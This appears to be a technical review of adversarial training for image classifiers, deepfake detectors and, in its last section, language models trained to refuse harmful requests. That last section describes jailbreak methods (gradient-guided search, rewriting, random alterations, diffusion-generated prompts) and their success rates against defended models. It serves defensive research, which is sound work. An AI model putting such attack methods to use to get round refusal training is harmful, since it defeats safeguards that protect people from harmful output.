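A defender can train on several kinds of attack together to try to cover what each one misses. The 2019 experiments tested this by attacking each image in two ways and training on the more harmful result. Combining L-infinity and L2 attacks doubled the computation and raised the best held-out average only from 50.7 to 50.9.

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proved that in some problems a model robust to one kind of perturbation cannot be robust to another. Its example has one strong feature and many weak ones. Suppose the label is +1 or −1, and the strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each of 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. One attacker has an L-infinity budget of 0.06, and the other has an L1 budget of 2.

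The L-infinity attacker can't fool a classifier that uses only the strong feature, because it can't change that feature's sign, but the L1 attacker can turn +1 into −1. For a classifier that adds up the weak features, the sum is about 300 for the positive class, with a standard deviation of 100, so without an attack its sign is wrong only 0.13% of the time. The L1 attacker can move this sum by at most 2, which hardly matters, but the L-infinity attacker can move it by 600, from 300 to −300.

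No combination of the features avoids this. The L-infinity attacker can shift the weak features of a positive example to values typical of the negative class, and the L1 attacker can flip the strong feature of a negative example. The two resulting examples follow the same distribution, so any answer a classifier gives is wrong for one of them, and its error averaged over the two attackers is at least one half. Tramèr and Boneh proved nearly the same result for L-infinity attacks and small rotations or shifts of an image, where a rotation or shift can hide the strong feature by moving it among the weak ones.

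They don't claim that photographs have this structure, and their experiments found a much milder conflict. On CIFAR-10, a network trained only on L-infinity attacks with a budget of 4/255 resisted them on 71.0% of test images, and one trained only on L1 attacks resisted those on 66.2%. If there were no conflict, a single network could resist both on 66.2% of the images. A network trained on the worse of the two attacks for each image resisted both on 61.1%, compared with 16.4% for the network trained only on L-infinity attacks. Across their experiments, the shortfall from the result expected without a conflict was usually 5 to 10 percentage points.

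Some of this loss may come from a shortage of data rather than a true conflict. The networks trained on several attacks reached 100% accuracy on their training images, so the robust generalisation gap had grown, and Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorised those images. The two also found that, on most images, the networks were robust either to every attack or to none, which fits the view that some images are harder than others, whatever the attack.

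Results were worse on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. Networks trained on L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks together resisted all three on only about half of the test images. The threshold filters described earlier are part of the reason. A filter that outputs zero up to a pixel value of 0.3 has no gradient there, so PGD gets no signal that raising the pixel further would have an effect. L1 and L2 attacks are allowed to raise a pixel by more than 0.3, unlike an L-infinity attack with that budget, but without a gradient PGD fails to find these changes, and the network looks robust to L1 and L2 attacks during training. Attacks that don't use gradients revealed that it was still vulnerable.

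A model that resists each attack separately can still be vulnerable to an attacker who combines them. Tramèr and Boneh tested a part-strength rotation and shift followed by a part-strength L-infinity perturbation. Compared with an attacker who had to choose one or the other, this combination lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Combining L-infinity and L1 attacks lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%, as their theory for nearly linear models predicts.

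Training on several norms can still help against other kinds of attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues tested Meta Noise Generation, a method that learns what noise to add during training so that the network resists attacks in several norms. On their CIFAR-10 benchmark, it averaged 51.1% over the eight unforeseen attacks, compared with 39.8% for L-infinity training and 7.4% for ordinary training. So the tiny gain from joint training in 2019 may be due more to that particular pair of norms than to training on several norms in general.

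### Training within a perceptual distance

Instead of listing attacks, a defender can try to describe everything that looks the same to a person. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used a distance called LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which compares what a neural network computes from two images:

$$d(x_1,x_2)=\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2 .$$

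Here φ(x) lists the outputs of all the network's layers for image x, rescaled so that large layers don't dominate. A slight warp changes many pixels but few of these outputs, so the distance stays small. The perturbation set contains every image within a distance ε of the original. Its shape is too complicated for the simple clipping step of PGD, so the attack maximises

$$\ell(\tilde x)-\lambda\max\big(0,\ d(x,\tilde x)-\varepsilon\big),$$

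where ℓ is the amount by which the best wrong class outscores the right one. The second term is zero inside the set and grows with the distance beyond it, and the attack adjusts λ until the result stays inside. Perceptual adversarial training uses a faster version of this attack.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested five attacks (L-infinity, L2, JPEG, warping and recolouring) on 100 classes of ImageNet and counted an image as robust only if all five failed. The share of robust images was 0.5% with L-infinity training, 12.3% with L2 training and 32.5% with perceptual training. They also asked people online how noticeable seven kinds of perturbation were, and the answers agreed well with LPIPS.

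The five attacks were not entirely new to the model, though. It had not trained on the L2 or warping attacks themselves, but Laidlaw and colleagues show that the perceptual set it did train on nearly contains them. The result therefore shows the value of choosing a broad set, but is weaker evidence of robustness to changes outside it. Pasted stickers, for example, are visible and so fall outside the set by design.

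Perceptual training also fails to make models robust to perceptual attacks within the bound used in training. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) reports that a perceptually trained CIFAR-10 model had only 9.8% accuracy under the perceptual attack, even with half the budget used in training, and proposes a way to improve this accuracy.

### Penalising variation

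Dai and colleagues start from the observation that a model can give the right answer under every attack allowed in training and still come close to failing under the strongest ones. Suppose the right class leads by 5 points on an unattacked image and by 0.5 under the worst attack with a budget of 8/255. If the lead keeps shrinking at that rate, it will disappear before the budget reaches 9/255. A model whose lead falls from 2 to 1.5 is less confident on the unattacked image but would still classify it correctly under a much larger attack.

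Their method, variation regularisation, rewards the second kind of model. It adds a penalty to the training objective:

$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)+\lambda\max_{\delta',\,\delta''\in\Delta}\|h(x+\delta')-h(x+\delta'')\|_2 .$$

The penalty is the largest difference between the model's outputs h at any two points of the perturbation set. Dai and colleagues call the average of this difference over all images the variation. They proved that the extra loss under a broader kind of attack is at most a constant times the variation over the broader perturbation set. The defender can't measure that variation, but if it is always limited by the variation over the perturbation set used in training, reducing the variation in training also limits it under the broader attack.

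Whether such a link exists depends on the model and the attacks. Dai and colleagues proved that one exists between different norms for a restricted class of linear models. For neural networks, they only measured it. In 315 saved networks for each training norm, variation over a larger set grew at most in proportion to variation over the smaller one.

The CIFAR-10 results below are for a ResNet-18. In the last column, an image counts as robust only if the model resists all five attacks: the training attack, a stronger L-infinity attack, a stronger L2 attack, warping and recolouring.

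| Training | Clean accuracy | Training attack or warping | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity 8/255 | 82.8% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| The same, with the penalty | 72.9% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| L2 0.5 | 88.5% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| The same, with the penalty | 85.2% | 34.4% | 11.8% |

The gains are large in relative terms, but the best of these models still fails on seven out of eight images. With L-infinity training, the penalty also lowers clean accuracy by 10 points, and by 13 in a larger network.

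Combining the penalty with perceptual training worked better. With a perceptual budget of 0.5, accuracy under all four other attacks combined (L-infinity, L2, warping and recolouring) rose from 2.1% to 24.9%, while clean accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 85.1%. Accuracy under warping alone rose from 5.8% to 44.9%, but accuracy under L-infinity and L2 attacks dropped by about 7 points each, so the conflict between kinds of attack remained. With a budget of 1, the penalty raised accuracy under the perceptual attack from 9.8% to 30.8%, but raised accuracy under the other four combined only from 27.8% to 28.8%.

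Kaufmann and colleagues later tested both methods against their own eight attacks, using 100 ImageNet classes. Most of these attacks were not used to develop either method, so this is the better test.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Average of eight attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.7% | 3.2% |
| L-infinity 8/255 | 79.7% | 17.5% |
| L2 4,800/255 | 71.6% | 25.0% |
| Perceptual | 75.0% | 26.2% |
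| Perceptual, with the penalty | 69.4% | 29.5% |

Perceptual training is hardly better here than L2 training with a large budget, although it keeps more clean accuracy. (The paper's main text gives the L2 figure as 22.6%, which would make the advantage somewhat larger.) In the test by Laidlaw and colleagues, perceptual training more than doubled the accuracy of L2 training. The two tests use different measures, but the most likely reason for the difference is that fewer of the new attacks fall within the perceptual set.

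### Deepfake detectors in 2026

A benchmark from January 2026 shows that adversarial training against one attack can fail to protect against another, even when both have the same norm and budget. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) trained five detectors to decide whether a picture of a face is real or manipulated. They used three attacks, all with an L-infinity budget of 9/255: PGD; FGSM, the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues; and FPBA, which also alters the image's frequency pattern and was designed to fool detectors of this kind. The success rates below are shares of all attacked images.

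After training on PGD images, the SPSL detector misclassified only 0.14% of new PGD images, but 42.7% of FGSM images and 35.7% of FPBA images. Across the five detectors, the average misclassification rate was 0.1% for PGD and 31% for FGSM. Training on FGSM images reversed the pattern, with PGD attacks succeeding between 7.9% and 72.0% of the time.

This is odd if adversarial training works as intended, because both attacks stay within the same perturbation set, and a detector that resists the worst change in the set would also resist FGSM. The probable explanation is that Serrano and colleagues computed the attacked images only once, on detectors trained without attacks, and then mixed them into the training data as a fixed fifth of the total. Standard adversarial training computes new attacks against the current model at every step. A detector trained on fixed images can learn to recognise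 the traces that PGD leaves without becoming stable under other changes of the same size. Serrano and colleagues also computed the test attacks only on the undefended detectors, so the near-zero success rates may be misleading.

The results are therefore evidence less about the limits of a perturbation set than about a shortcut in covering it. They still show how easily a defence can fit one attack algorithm. When Serrano and colleagues trained on all three attacks, the attacks' average success rate fell to 1.1%. An attack left out of training and used for testing succeeded between 29.7% and 35.7% of the time.

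Changing the source of the images removed most of the benefit. On a second collection of deepfakes, made by a different method, attacks computed on an undefended detector of the same design fooled the undefended detectors 53% of the time and those trained on all three attacks 59.1%. These figures give no sign that the training helped, though they overstate the effect of the attacks, because the detectors make more mistakes on this collection even without an attack and those mistakes count as successes for the attacker.

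### Can any defence cover every change?

A sceptic can object that these experiments test for something impossible, because some changes will always lie outside the set a defender trains on. According to the theory described earlier, a learner facing an unknown perturbation set needs either information about the attacks or assumptions about them. It would then be unsurprising for a model trained on eight attacks to fail on a ninth.

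Kaufmann and colleagues found that people classify attacked images much more accurately than neural networks do. They tested eight attacks, with four paid raters labeling each image and the majority vote deciding the label. The raters chose the right label for 91.2% of the attacked images and 95.4% of the originals. Their accuracy fell substantially only under the Glitch attack, to 80.2%. The best network averaged 27.7% under the same eight attacks.

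That comparison overstates people's advantage, because the attacks used a network's gradients, and nobody can compute a rater's. It is fairer to compare the raters with networks that see images made to fool a different network. On images made to fool a ResNet-50, two ordinary networks of other designs averaged 60.0% and 67.7% accuracy, down from 78.5% and 82.1% on clean images. They lost 14 to 19 points, while the raters lost 4. The attacks in this test were probably weaker than those the raters faced, since the ResNet-50 itself still got 13.2% right instead of 1.6%. People are still clearly more robust, but by much less than the first comparison suggests.

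The reply answers one form of the objection. People tolerate warping, snow, blockiness and coloured overlays with the same visual system, so robustness to one of these changes does not rule out robustness to the others, whereas in Tramèr and Boneh's example it does. The reply is less useful to someone defending a system now, because an attacker needs only one change that works and can keep looking for it. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of advertisers who alter the pixels of their ads to get past blockers trained on the previous generation of ads, and researchers have found new ways to beat Go programs that had trained against the old ones.

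## Comparisons across many trained models

An experiment on a few networks can't show whether a failure is typical of adversarial training or specific to one design or training run. Researchers have published hundreds of adversarially trained networks, and running the same tests on all of them shows how common a failure is and whether networks that do better on the standard test also do better on other tests.

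Such comparisons are weaker evidence about causes, because finished networks differ in many ways at once. Zimmerli and colleagues compared 36 vision models and found that a tenfold increase in model size was associated with a drop of 13.4 percentage points in attack success, about four times the drop associated with a tenfold increase in data. But larger models also tended to be trained on more data, so neither figure isolates a single cause. Isolating one requires networks that differ in only one respect, like those Schmidt and colleagues trained on subsets of CIFAR-10.

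### Robust accuracy on changed images

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, tested 706 networks, collecting 187 from other researchers and training the rest themselves. In one set of tests, they used the same attack as in training but changed the images. Fifteen of the 23 changes were corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and altered contrast, each at five strengths. The other eight were new image datasets, four for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. Some of these repeat the original collection method, while others contain artistic renditions or objects seen from unusual angles.

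In the other set of tests they kept the ordinary test images and used six unfamiliar attacks: a larger budget in the training norm, a different norm, two attacks limited by the perceptual distance LPIPS, warping, and recolouring. The table gives the average fall in robust accuracy, in percentage points. (The 15 networks it omits had trained for other perturbations or for corruptions.)

| Training | Networks | Changed images | Unfamiliar attacks |
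|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 396 | 18 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 239 | 20 | 42 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 56 | 27 | 22 |

The fall of 42 points is partly due to larger attacks, because Li and colleagues tested the L2 networks with twice their training budget and with L-infinity changes of 8/255, which can be larger still. For the L-infinity networks on CIFAR-10, the average fall on changed images was 18 points, but it was 38 points on artistic renditions, 32 under altered contrast and 30 in fog.

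These falls include images that the network gets wrong even without an attack, which are not blind spots. Those images can be excluded by using the published accuracies to calculate the share of correctly classified images that the network misclassifies under attack.

| Network, by rank on the ordinary test | Clean accuracy, ordinary → changed | Robust accuracy, ordinary → changed | Share broken, ordinary → changed |
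|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1st | 93.2% → 76.0% | 70.7% → 44.4% | 24% → 42% |
| CIFAR-10, 111th | 83.3% → 64.9% | 43.3% → 25.3% | 48% → 61% |
| ImageNet, 1st | 78.9% → 45.8% | 59.8% → 23.6% | 24% → 49% |
| ImageNet, 20th | 74.0% → 37.0% | 45.8% → 14.7% | 38% → 60% |

Blind spots also appear under natural shifts, where nobody chooses a contrast setting to produce them, as happens in the scale-and-shift attack. Better defences reduce these blind spots, but many remain. On changed images, the best CIFAR-10 network loses 42% of its correct answers to the attack, compared with 61% for the weaker one.

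Progress on the standard test carries over to robustness under a shift. The best CIFAR-10 network keeps 63% of its robust accuracy under the shift, while the weaker one keeps 58%. Li and colleagues stress that the most robust networks lose the most, which is true in percentage points. The best network loses 26 points and the weaker one 18, because the best network starts with higher robust accuracy.

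These averages can't show why models fail on the extra images. The changed images may lie where training gave little protection, or they may simply be harder, which is also the rival explanation for the 2019 distance charts. For example, ImageNet-A, one of the ImageNet collections, consists of pictures chosen because ordinary networks misclassify them.

### Predicting one kind of robustness from another

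For most of the changed image sets, robust accuracy on the ordinary test images predicts robust accuracy on the changed ones very well. Li and colleagues fitted straight lines and measured the fit by R², the share of the variation among networks that the line accounts for. It exceeded 0.9 for most shifts. For L-infinity training on CIFAR-10, their published figures imply roughly this line for the average over all the changed images:

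$$\text{robust accuracy on changed images}\approx 0.71\times\text{robust accuracy on ordinary images}-5 .$$

On CIFAR-10, a gain of 10 points in robust accuracy on ordinary images comes with a gain of about 7 points on changed images. The corresponding gain is about 5 points on ImageNet, and only about 1 point on ImageNet images with fog. Extending the lines to perfect robust accuracy on ordinary images gives 66% on changed CIFAR-10 images and 43% on changed ImageNet images. Li and colleagues conclude that existing methods are unlikely to get much further. However, the extrapolation goes well beyond any existing network, and a new method could depart from the line.

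Extra training data mostly moved networks along the line. For one network design on CIFAR-10, adding generated images raised robust accuracy from 57.2% to 66.2% on ordinary test images and from 35.9% to 42.8% on changed ones. The gain on changed images is within half a point of what the line predicts. If gaps in the training data were the main problem on changed images, varied extra data might have helped more than the line predicts. But the generated images imitated CIFAR-10, so they may have left the same gaps.

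A network's score on the standard test predicts its robustness to unfamiliar attacks much less well. R² stayed above 0.7 when only the norm or the budget changed, but for L-infinity networks on CIFAR-10 it was close to zero for warping and for one of the LPIPS attacks.

For example, two networks with the same design reach 53.5% and 53.8% robust accuracy on the ordinary test, but average 27.8% and 46.2% against the six unfamiliar attacks. The first comes from Rice and colleagues' plain PGD training. The second also uses hypersphere embedding, which rescales the network's features and final weights to a fixed length. Some of its lead may come from attacks that work poorly with this unusual rescaling.

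The correlations also depend on which networks are included. Li and colleagues excluded networks whose clean and robust accuracy added up to less than 110%, leaving 557. When they raised this threshold, the fit became considerably worse for noise, fog, contrast and artistic renditions, so the networks that deviate from the trend are mostly ones with high combined accuracy. Under unseen attacks, the published L2 networks followed a different line from the ones Li and colleagues had trained, and removing either group improved the fit. Croce and colleagues had earlier found a similar positive trend on three modified versions of CIFAR-10, but with far fewer networks, all of closely related designs.

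Individual networks can also fail in ways that no trend predicts. One lost 46 points of robust accuracy under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9. Three other networks trained by the same method did not have this problem, and Li and colleagues could not explain the large drop.

### Everything a network accepts as a cat

A different comparison leaves test images aside and asks what else a network would accept. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all possible images that a network assigns to a class c with more than 90% confidence:

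$$\{x\in[0,1]^D:\ p(c\,|\,x)>0.9\}.$$

They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class. For CIFAR-10, D is 3,072, the number of colour values in an image.

Nobody can list such a set, so they drew samples from it. Each sample starts as random noise. A procedure much like PGD, but with no perturbation budget, then raises the probability the network assigns to a class, such as "cat", until it exceeds 90%. The only limit is that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1.

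With up to a million samples, they estimated the set's dimension in two ways. The participation ratio counts the directions in which the samples vary substantially:

$$d_{\mathrm{PR}}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

where λ₁ to λ_D are the variances along the samples' principal directions. Variances of 9, 9 and 0 give 18²/162 = 2. Variances of 9, 1 and 1 give 11²/83, or about 1.5, because one direction dominates.

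The two-nearest-neighbour method estimates dimension from each sample's distances to its closest and second-closest neighbours. On a flat sheet, half of all points have a second neighbour at least 41% farther away than the first. In 20 dimensions the figure is only 3.5%, and it shrinks further as the dimension rises. The method underestimates high dimensions unless there are enormous numbers of samples, so its values for networks are lower bounds.

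| Set of images | Participation ratio | Two nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Standard CIFAR-10 network, one class | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks, one class | about 250 | at least 150 |

On ImageNet, the participation ratio was about 20 for photographs of one class and over 130,000, out of a possible 150,528, for the images a standard network accepted as a class. In CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, the ratio was over 135,000 both for images matched to "a photo of a bedroom" and for images matched to a string of gibberish. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues infer that networks accept exponentially many images that people would reject.

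### The ellipsoid argument

A set that spreads in almost every direction should come close to almost every image, and then a small change would be enough to enter it. Salvatore and colleagues made this precise for a simplified set, an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big(0,\ \sqrt{d/6}-R\Big)^2 .$$

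The derivation compares a random image with the ellipsoid's centre, which is also random. A value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has variance 1/12, so the mean squared difference between the image and the centre is 1/6 on each coordinate. The ellipsoid has no width in D − d directions, so the full difference remains there and gives the first term. In the other d directions, the image lies about √(d/6) from the centre. The ellipsoid extends towards it by about R, the root mean square of its half-axes, so only the distance beyond R counts.

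Salvatore and colleagues drew the half-axes evenly from 6 to 30, which makes R about 19.3. With D = 3,072, the formula then gives these values:

| Dimension d | Expected squared distance |
|---|---|
| 20 | 509 |
| 250 | 470 |
| 1,000 | 345 |
| 2,000 | 179 |
| 3,060 | 13 |

For a full-dimensional ellipsoid, the formula gives a squared distance of about 11, although Salvatore and colleagues quote about 50. Both figures are a sharp fall, but neither is small enough to explain the attacks. Changing every value by 8/255 moves an image by a squared distance of only 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3, which usually wouldn't be enough to reach even the ellipsoid with 3,060 dimensions. Reducing the dimension from 250 to 20 adds only 8% to the squared distance, so there is little reason to expect that the last step towards the dimension of photographs would make robust networks much safer.

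### Eighteen networks

If the argument is right, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional sets, and those sets should lie farther from random images. Salvatore and colleagues found both patterns in 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, with robust accuracies from 0% to about 74%. As robustness increased, the participation ratio fell from about 3,060 to about 250, and the squared distance from random noise rose from near zero to about 600, although none of the networks had been trained to reduce the dimension. ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

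However, the relation is loose. One network resists attack on 43% of test images, yet its participation ratio ranges from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. Evidently, a network can become much more robust while its sets still vary in more than a thousand directions.

Even the most robust networks accept images that mean nothing to a person, and most of their samples look like noise. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, recognisable animals appeared only in the classes with the lowest dimensions, such as deer (80), dogs (133) and horses (140). The main directions in which robust networks' samples vary are barely closer to those of photographs than expected by chance. Their samples also contain too much fine detail, though less than those of standard networks.

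### Weaknesses of the dimension estimates

The figure of 3,060 may reflect the starting noise more than the network. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,072/(1 + 3,072/1,000,000), or 3,063. If a standard network's set lies very close to any noise image, the procedure hardly changes the image before it stops, so the samples keep the dimension of the noise. The result still shows that the network will classify almost any noise image as a cat after a tiny change. But the two predictions are not independent, because a set that is farther away forces larger changes to the noise, and those changes alone can lower the measured dimension.

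*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) also shows that the participation ratio is highly biased when samples are few. A million samples are enough to make that bias small for CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of only about 131,000, so the standard network's value of over 130,000 is again roughly what noise would give.

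An older method suggests that noisy starting points do not fully explain the high dimensions. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) started from training images of other classes and allowed changes only within a random slice of image space. If slices with d dimensions reliably contain an image that the network accepts, the accepted set has roughly D − d dimensions or more, where D is the dimension of image space. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was above 3,000 for every class.

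But in that study, dimension rose with the size of the training set, and networks with higher-dimensional sets coped better with noise and other corruptions. Averaging the outputs of several networks was an exception, since it improved accuracy and lowered the dimension. The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because these networks were not adversarially trained and random corruption is different from an attack. Together, they show that lower dimension doesn't always mean a better network.

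The 90% threshold is also a problem because robust networks are less confident. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that robust networks typically have 60% to 70% confidence on test images they classify correctly, compared with 95% or more for standard networks. The threshold therefore leaves out many real cats that a robust network recognises. Dividing all of a network's output scores by two would shrink its 90% sets without changing its decisions, so robust accuracy would stay the same. Differences in confidence alone could therefore explain part of the correlation across the 18 networks. A fairer test would first adjust the networks to the same typical confidence on real photographs.

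The comparison with people is also lopsided, because photographs of cats are only a small part of what a person would accept as a cat. Faint noise can move a photograph in all 3,072 directions and leave the cat visible. The set of images people would accept as cats must therefore be larger than the figures of 10 and 20 suggest, although the network's noise images clearly don't belong in it.

### Gaps in the data or sets that are too large

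Zhang and colleagues blame gaps in the training data, while Salvatore and colleagues blame networks that accept far too many inputs. The two accounts overlap a good deal. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, point out that when low-dimensional data sit in a high-dimensional space, an attacker can move away from the data in many directions. Training images don't cover most of those directions, so a network may accept too many inputs there. Both accounts also imply that more data should help. Salvatore and colleagues think generated training images work because they bring the set of inputs a network accepts closer to the real data.

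Each explanation fits a different result best. Sets that reach almost everywhere would explain why attacks defeat a standard network on practically every image, including the ones it trained on, but not why Schmidt and colleagues' network was so much more robust on its training images than on test images. The network's sets are the same in both cases, so a single dimension can't account for the difference. The sets would have to come closer to new images than to training images, which is essentially the claim that the data leave gaps.

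Croce and colleagues tested how well networks' confidence separated CIFAR-10 test images from images in other datasets, such as house numbers and textures. Networks trained against L-infinity attacks were generally worse at this than standard networks, which also fits poorly with the idea that robust networks simply accept fewer inputs. However, the images from other datasets were real pictures, and a network could become stricter about noise without becoming stricter about real pictures.

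Training experiments could separate the two accounts. One would keep the training images fixed and penalise the network for accepting noise-like images, in a way that changes its decisions as well as its confidence. If the sets shrank and robustness on new and changed images rose, excessive acceptance would be a cause of the failures, but if robustness stayed the same, the high dimension would be only a symptom. The reverse experiment would add a missing kind of image to the training data, such as foggy photographs. If robustness in fog improved while the sets kept their dimension, that would favour the explanation based on gaps in the training data.

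Two existing networks allow a check without new training. They have nearly equal robust accuracy on the ordinary test, but 27.8% and 46.2% under unfamiliar attacks. If sets that are too large cause the failures under unfamiliar attacks, the network with 46.2% accuracy should have clearly smaller sets when both networks have the same typical confidence.

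## Language models and Go programs attacked after adversarial training

All of these networks classify images, and most of the tests limit how much the attacker may change an image. A language model must handle any text a user types, and a Go program must handle any legal move. Researchers have adapted adversarial training to both kinds of system and then attacked the trained systems.

### Training a language model to refuse

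Developers train language models to refuse requests for help with causing harm, and attackers look for prompts that get an answer anyway. An attack on an image classifier has to leave the picture recognisable, because a larger change could alter the correct label. Attacks on language models don't have to preserve the prompt's meaning, because the defender wants the model to avoid harmful answers whatever the prompt.

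PGD can't be applied to words directly, because it moves in small steps and no word is a small step away from "cat". Some methods search through actual words instead, which takes a lot of computation. A cheaper approach perturbs the prompt's internal representation. A language model first converts each token (a word or part of a word) into an embedding, a list of numbers, and training can change those numbers by any amount. It looks for the change δ that maximises

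$$\log p(y_{\mathrm{harm}}\,|\,x+\delta)-\log p(y_{\mathrm{refuse}}\,|\,x+\delta).$$

Here x stands for the prompt's embeddings, y_harm for a harmful answer and y_refuse for a refusal. If the model gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.001 and the refusal a probability of 0.1, the expression is about −4.6. If a perturbation changes the probabilities to 0.02 and 0.01, the expression rises to about 0.7, and the harmful answer is now more likely than the refusal. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower this value under attack. A second term keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to its original answers, because the model could otherwise lower the value by refusing every request.

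The perturbed embeddings usually don't correspond to real words, so nobody could type them. Training on them still helps defend against attacks that use real text, as the results below show. In these experiments, the size limit that defines the perturbation set was so large that it had no practical effect, and only the number of attack steps restrained the perturbation.

### Gaps between the training prompts

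In February 2026, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues argued in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that such training covers too little of the range of ordinary prompts. A model may refuse an elaborate, optimised attack and then comply when someone simply rewords the same request. To explain this, they divide weaknesses into two kinds:

- A data-specific prompt is one that often goes with a harmful answer in natural language generally. Language models learn from much the same text, so a data-specific prompt tends to work on many of them.
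- A model-specific prompt rarely goes with a harmful answer in natural language but exploits a quirk of one model, and it usually fails on others.

They argue that perturbing the embeddings removes model-specific weaknesses, while data-specific ones remain wherever the training prompts leave gaps. Zhang and colleagues give a similar explanation of blind spots. However, the model fails on the reworded request without any further perturbation, so the request is not a blind spot as Zhang and colleagues define it.

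Hu and colleagues filled the gaps with prompts from a diffusion language model. Such a model learns how prompts and answers occur together, whereas most language models learn to predict what comes after a given text. It can therefore produce many different prompts for one kind of answer. For each of 100 harmful behaviours in a public benchmark, they generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that worked best on the model they wanted to defend. They then trained that model on these 1,600 prompts, perturbing the embeddings as before. Unlike the image generators used for CIFAR-10, the diffusion language model had learned from outside data, so it could add information that the original prompts lacked.

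A theorem supports the approach. Let M be the largest absolute value the loss can take. Let t be the total variation distance between the generated prompts and the natural prompts for the same answer, averaged over harmful answers. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of prompts, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The population robust risk and the risk on generated prompts then satisfy

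$$\big|R_{\mathrm{pop}}-R_{\mathrm{gen}}\big|\le 2Mt .$$

If M = 5 and t = 0.1, the two risks differ by at most 2Mt = 1, because the distributions differ on only a share t of the probability and the loss can change by at most 2M there.

The theorem gives little practical assurance, because the paper does not measure t. Two models of language that differ slightly at every word can differ greatly over a whole prompt. As t approaches 1, the bound allows any difference. The theorem also covers the average over everything the generator might produce, but the training used a selected 1.6% of the prompts.

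### What the new training improved

Hu and colleagues tested their models on 100 harmful behaviours from a different benchmark, using five kinds of attack. An automatic grader scored the answers, and a behaviour counted as broken if any attempt succeeded. The table gives the share of behaviours broken for Llama3-8B, a small open model from 2024.

| Adversarial training | Gradient-guided search | Rewriting by another model | Random alterations | Repeated plain requests | Generated prompts | Any of the five |
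|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Perturbed inner layers | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% |
| Perturbed embeddings and text attacks | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% |
| Generated prompts alone | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% |
| Generated prompts and perturbed embeddings | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% |

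The last row shows the new method's results. The share of behaviours that at least one attack broke was 36%, compared with 77% to 94% for the earlier methods of adversarial training. On Qwen2.5-14B, a somewhat larger model, the figure was 18%, compared with 75% to 93%.

These totals depend almost entirely on the generated prompts. For all three earlier methods on Llama3-8B, the last two columns are identical, so the other four attacks added no successes beyond those of the generated prompts. But the test prompts were generated the same way as the new method's training prompts. The new model was therefore tested on a kind of attack it had been trained against, applied to other behaviours, while the earlier models had not been trained against it.

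The published figures don't include the share broken by at least one of the other four attacks, but that share must be at least the highest of the four rates and at most their sum.

| Model and training | Any of the five attacks | Any of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, perturbed embeddings | 88% | 13–17% |
| Llama3-8B, perturbed embeddings and text attacks | 77% | 4–10% |
| Llama3-8B, new method | 36% | 8–18% |
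| Qwen2.5-14B, perturbed embeddings | 93% | 14–34% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, perturbed embeddings and text attacks | 75% | 5–7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, new method | 18% | 5–8% |

Without the generated prompts, the new method has no clear advantage over the best earlier one, and on Llama3-8B it may be slightly worse. The earlier method also had an advantage, because it had trained on a version of the gradient-guided search. Hu and colleagues would reply that the generated prompts are the best available substitute for natural ones. They show that these prompts are more varied than those of two other attacks, and that prompts made for Llama3-8B also work on more of the other models they tried. A fairer test would use rewordings written by people or by an unrelated method. The five attacks do not include the simple rewordings that motivate the paper, although rewriting by another model is fairly similar.

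The ablation is more informative because it removes one part of the training at a time. Training on generated prompts without perturbed embeddings lowered the success of such prompts to 23%, but random alterations still succeeded on 88% of the behaviours. With perturbed embeddings alone, random alterations never succeeded, but generated prompts succeeded 88% of the time. Each part protected against the attack that the other missed, which fits the distinction between covering more inputs and attacking harder around each one.

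Training on 16 prompts per behaviour instead of one also lowered the success rate of generated prompts, from 54% to 22%. The main experiment also used 16 but gave 32%, perhaps because its model was more helpful. The choice of prompts mattered even more than the number. When Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 least effective of the 1,000 generated prompts, the success rate was 61%, higher than with a single effective prompt.

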